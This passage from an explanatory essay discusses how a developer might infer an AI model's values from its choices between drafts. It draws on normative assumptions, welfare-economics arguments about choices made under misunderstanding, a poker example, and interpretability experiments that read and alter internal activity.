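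People use values to decide what to do as well as to predict, so two explanations that attribute different values to an assistant can differ in usefulness even if their predictions are identical. A developer who wanted to help the assistant achieve its aims would do one thing if the assistant wanted to give honest, kind replies and the opposite if it wanted to give dishonest, unkind ones. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* accepts that in physics, either of two theories that always make the same predictions will do.

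### Added assumptions and evidence from inside the model

People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and think a small number of them might be enough to infer values.

The tests above assume that neither the order of a list nor a random label is a reason to prefer a draft, and that a draft's value doesn't change when a worse one is added to the menu. Anyone who accepts these assumptions can use the decoy results to reject the third explanation in the table. These assumptions are easier to defend for an assistant than for a stranger, because the developer decides what ought to matter to the assistant.

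To reject the second explanation, the developer needs a different assumption, that the assistant uses the same planner whether or not a user gives it an aim. If the assistant reliably picks the more honest draft when a user asks for honesty, and the kinder one when a user asks for kindness, its planner can evidently carry out an aim. So when nobody gives it an aim, it isn't pursuing dishonesty and failing every time. An observer could always suppose that the assistant has two planners, but assuming it has one is modest, and the developer can state that assumption openly.

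Evidence other than choices can also help. Bernheim and Rangel would set aside choices that an agent made while misunderstanding its options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors wanted to be hit. Similarly, if the assistant can't describe the candid draft's comments on the plot afterwards, its rejection of that draft is weak evidence about its values.

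Asking the assistant which of its two choices it stands by is less useful than it seems because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, a choice between choices is another choice, made in its own circumstances. The answer could depend on the wording of the question or on which choice is listed first, and a further question about that answer would have the same problem.

A developer may also be able to look inside the assistant. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting as if he has that pair, and she stays in. She may want his money and think, from the probabilities, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that she will lose. Both explanations fit her action. If Alice were a computer program, someone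 could read its code to see whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it stays in when those chances are good or bad.

This works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else. Language models don't have named variables like this, so researchers have to work out what a pattern of internal activity represents. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan ran into this problem when their classifiers for two ethical theories turned out to rely partly on surface features of the test questions.

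Changing the assistant's internal activity would be more convincing than only reading it. Suppose the developer finds a pattern of activity that seems to represent honesty and weakens it. If the pattern does represent honesty and the assistant values it, the assistant should send the candid draft less often in both orders and on both menus. It should also respond less to a more serious plot fault, but still be able to say which draft is longer. If the decoy still shifts the log-odds by 0.7, its effect probably doesn't depend on how much the assistant cares about honesty. That result would also count against the third explanation, that the decoy's effect is just another thing the assistant wants.
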